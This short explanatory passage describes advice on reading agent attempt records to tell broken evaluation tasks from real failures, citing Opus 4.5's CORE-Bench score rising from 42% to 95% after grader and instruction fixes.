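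Anthropic advises reading the records of attempts to find out whether the agent or the test caused a failure. It says that when an agent fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which included tasks with ambiguous instructions and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools and instructions, it scored 95%.
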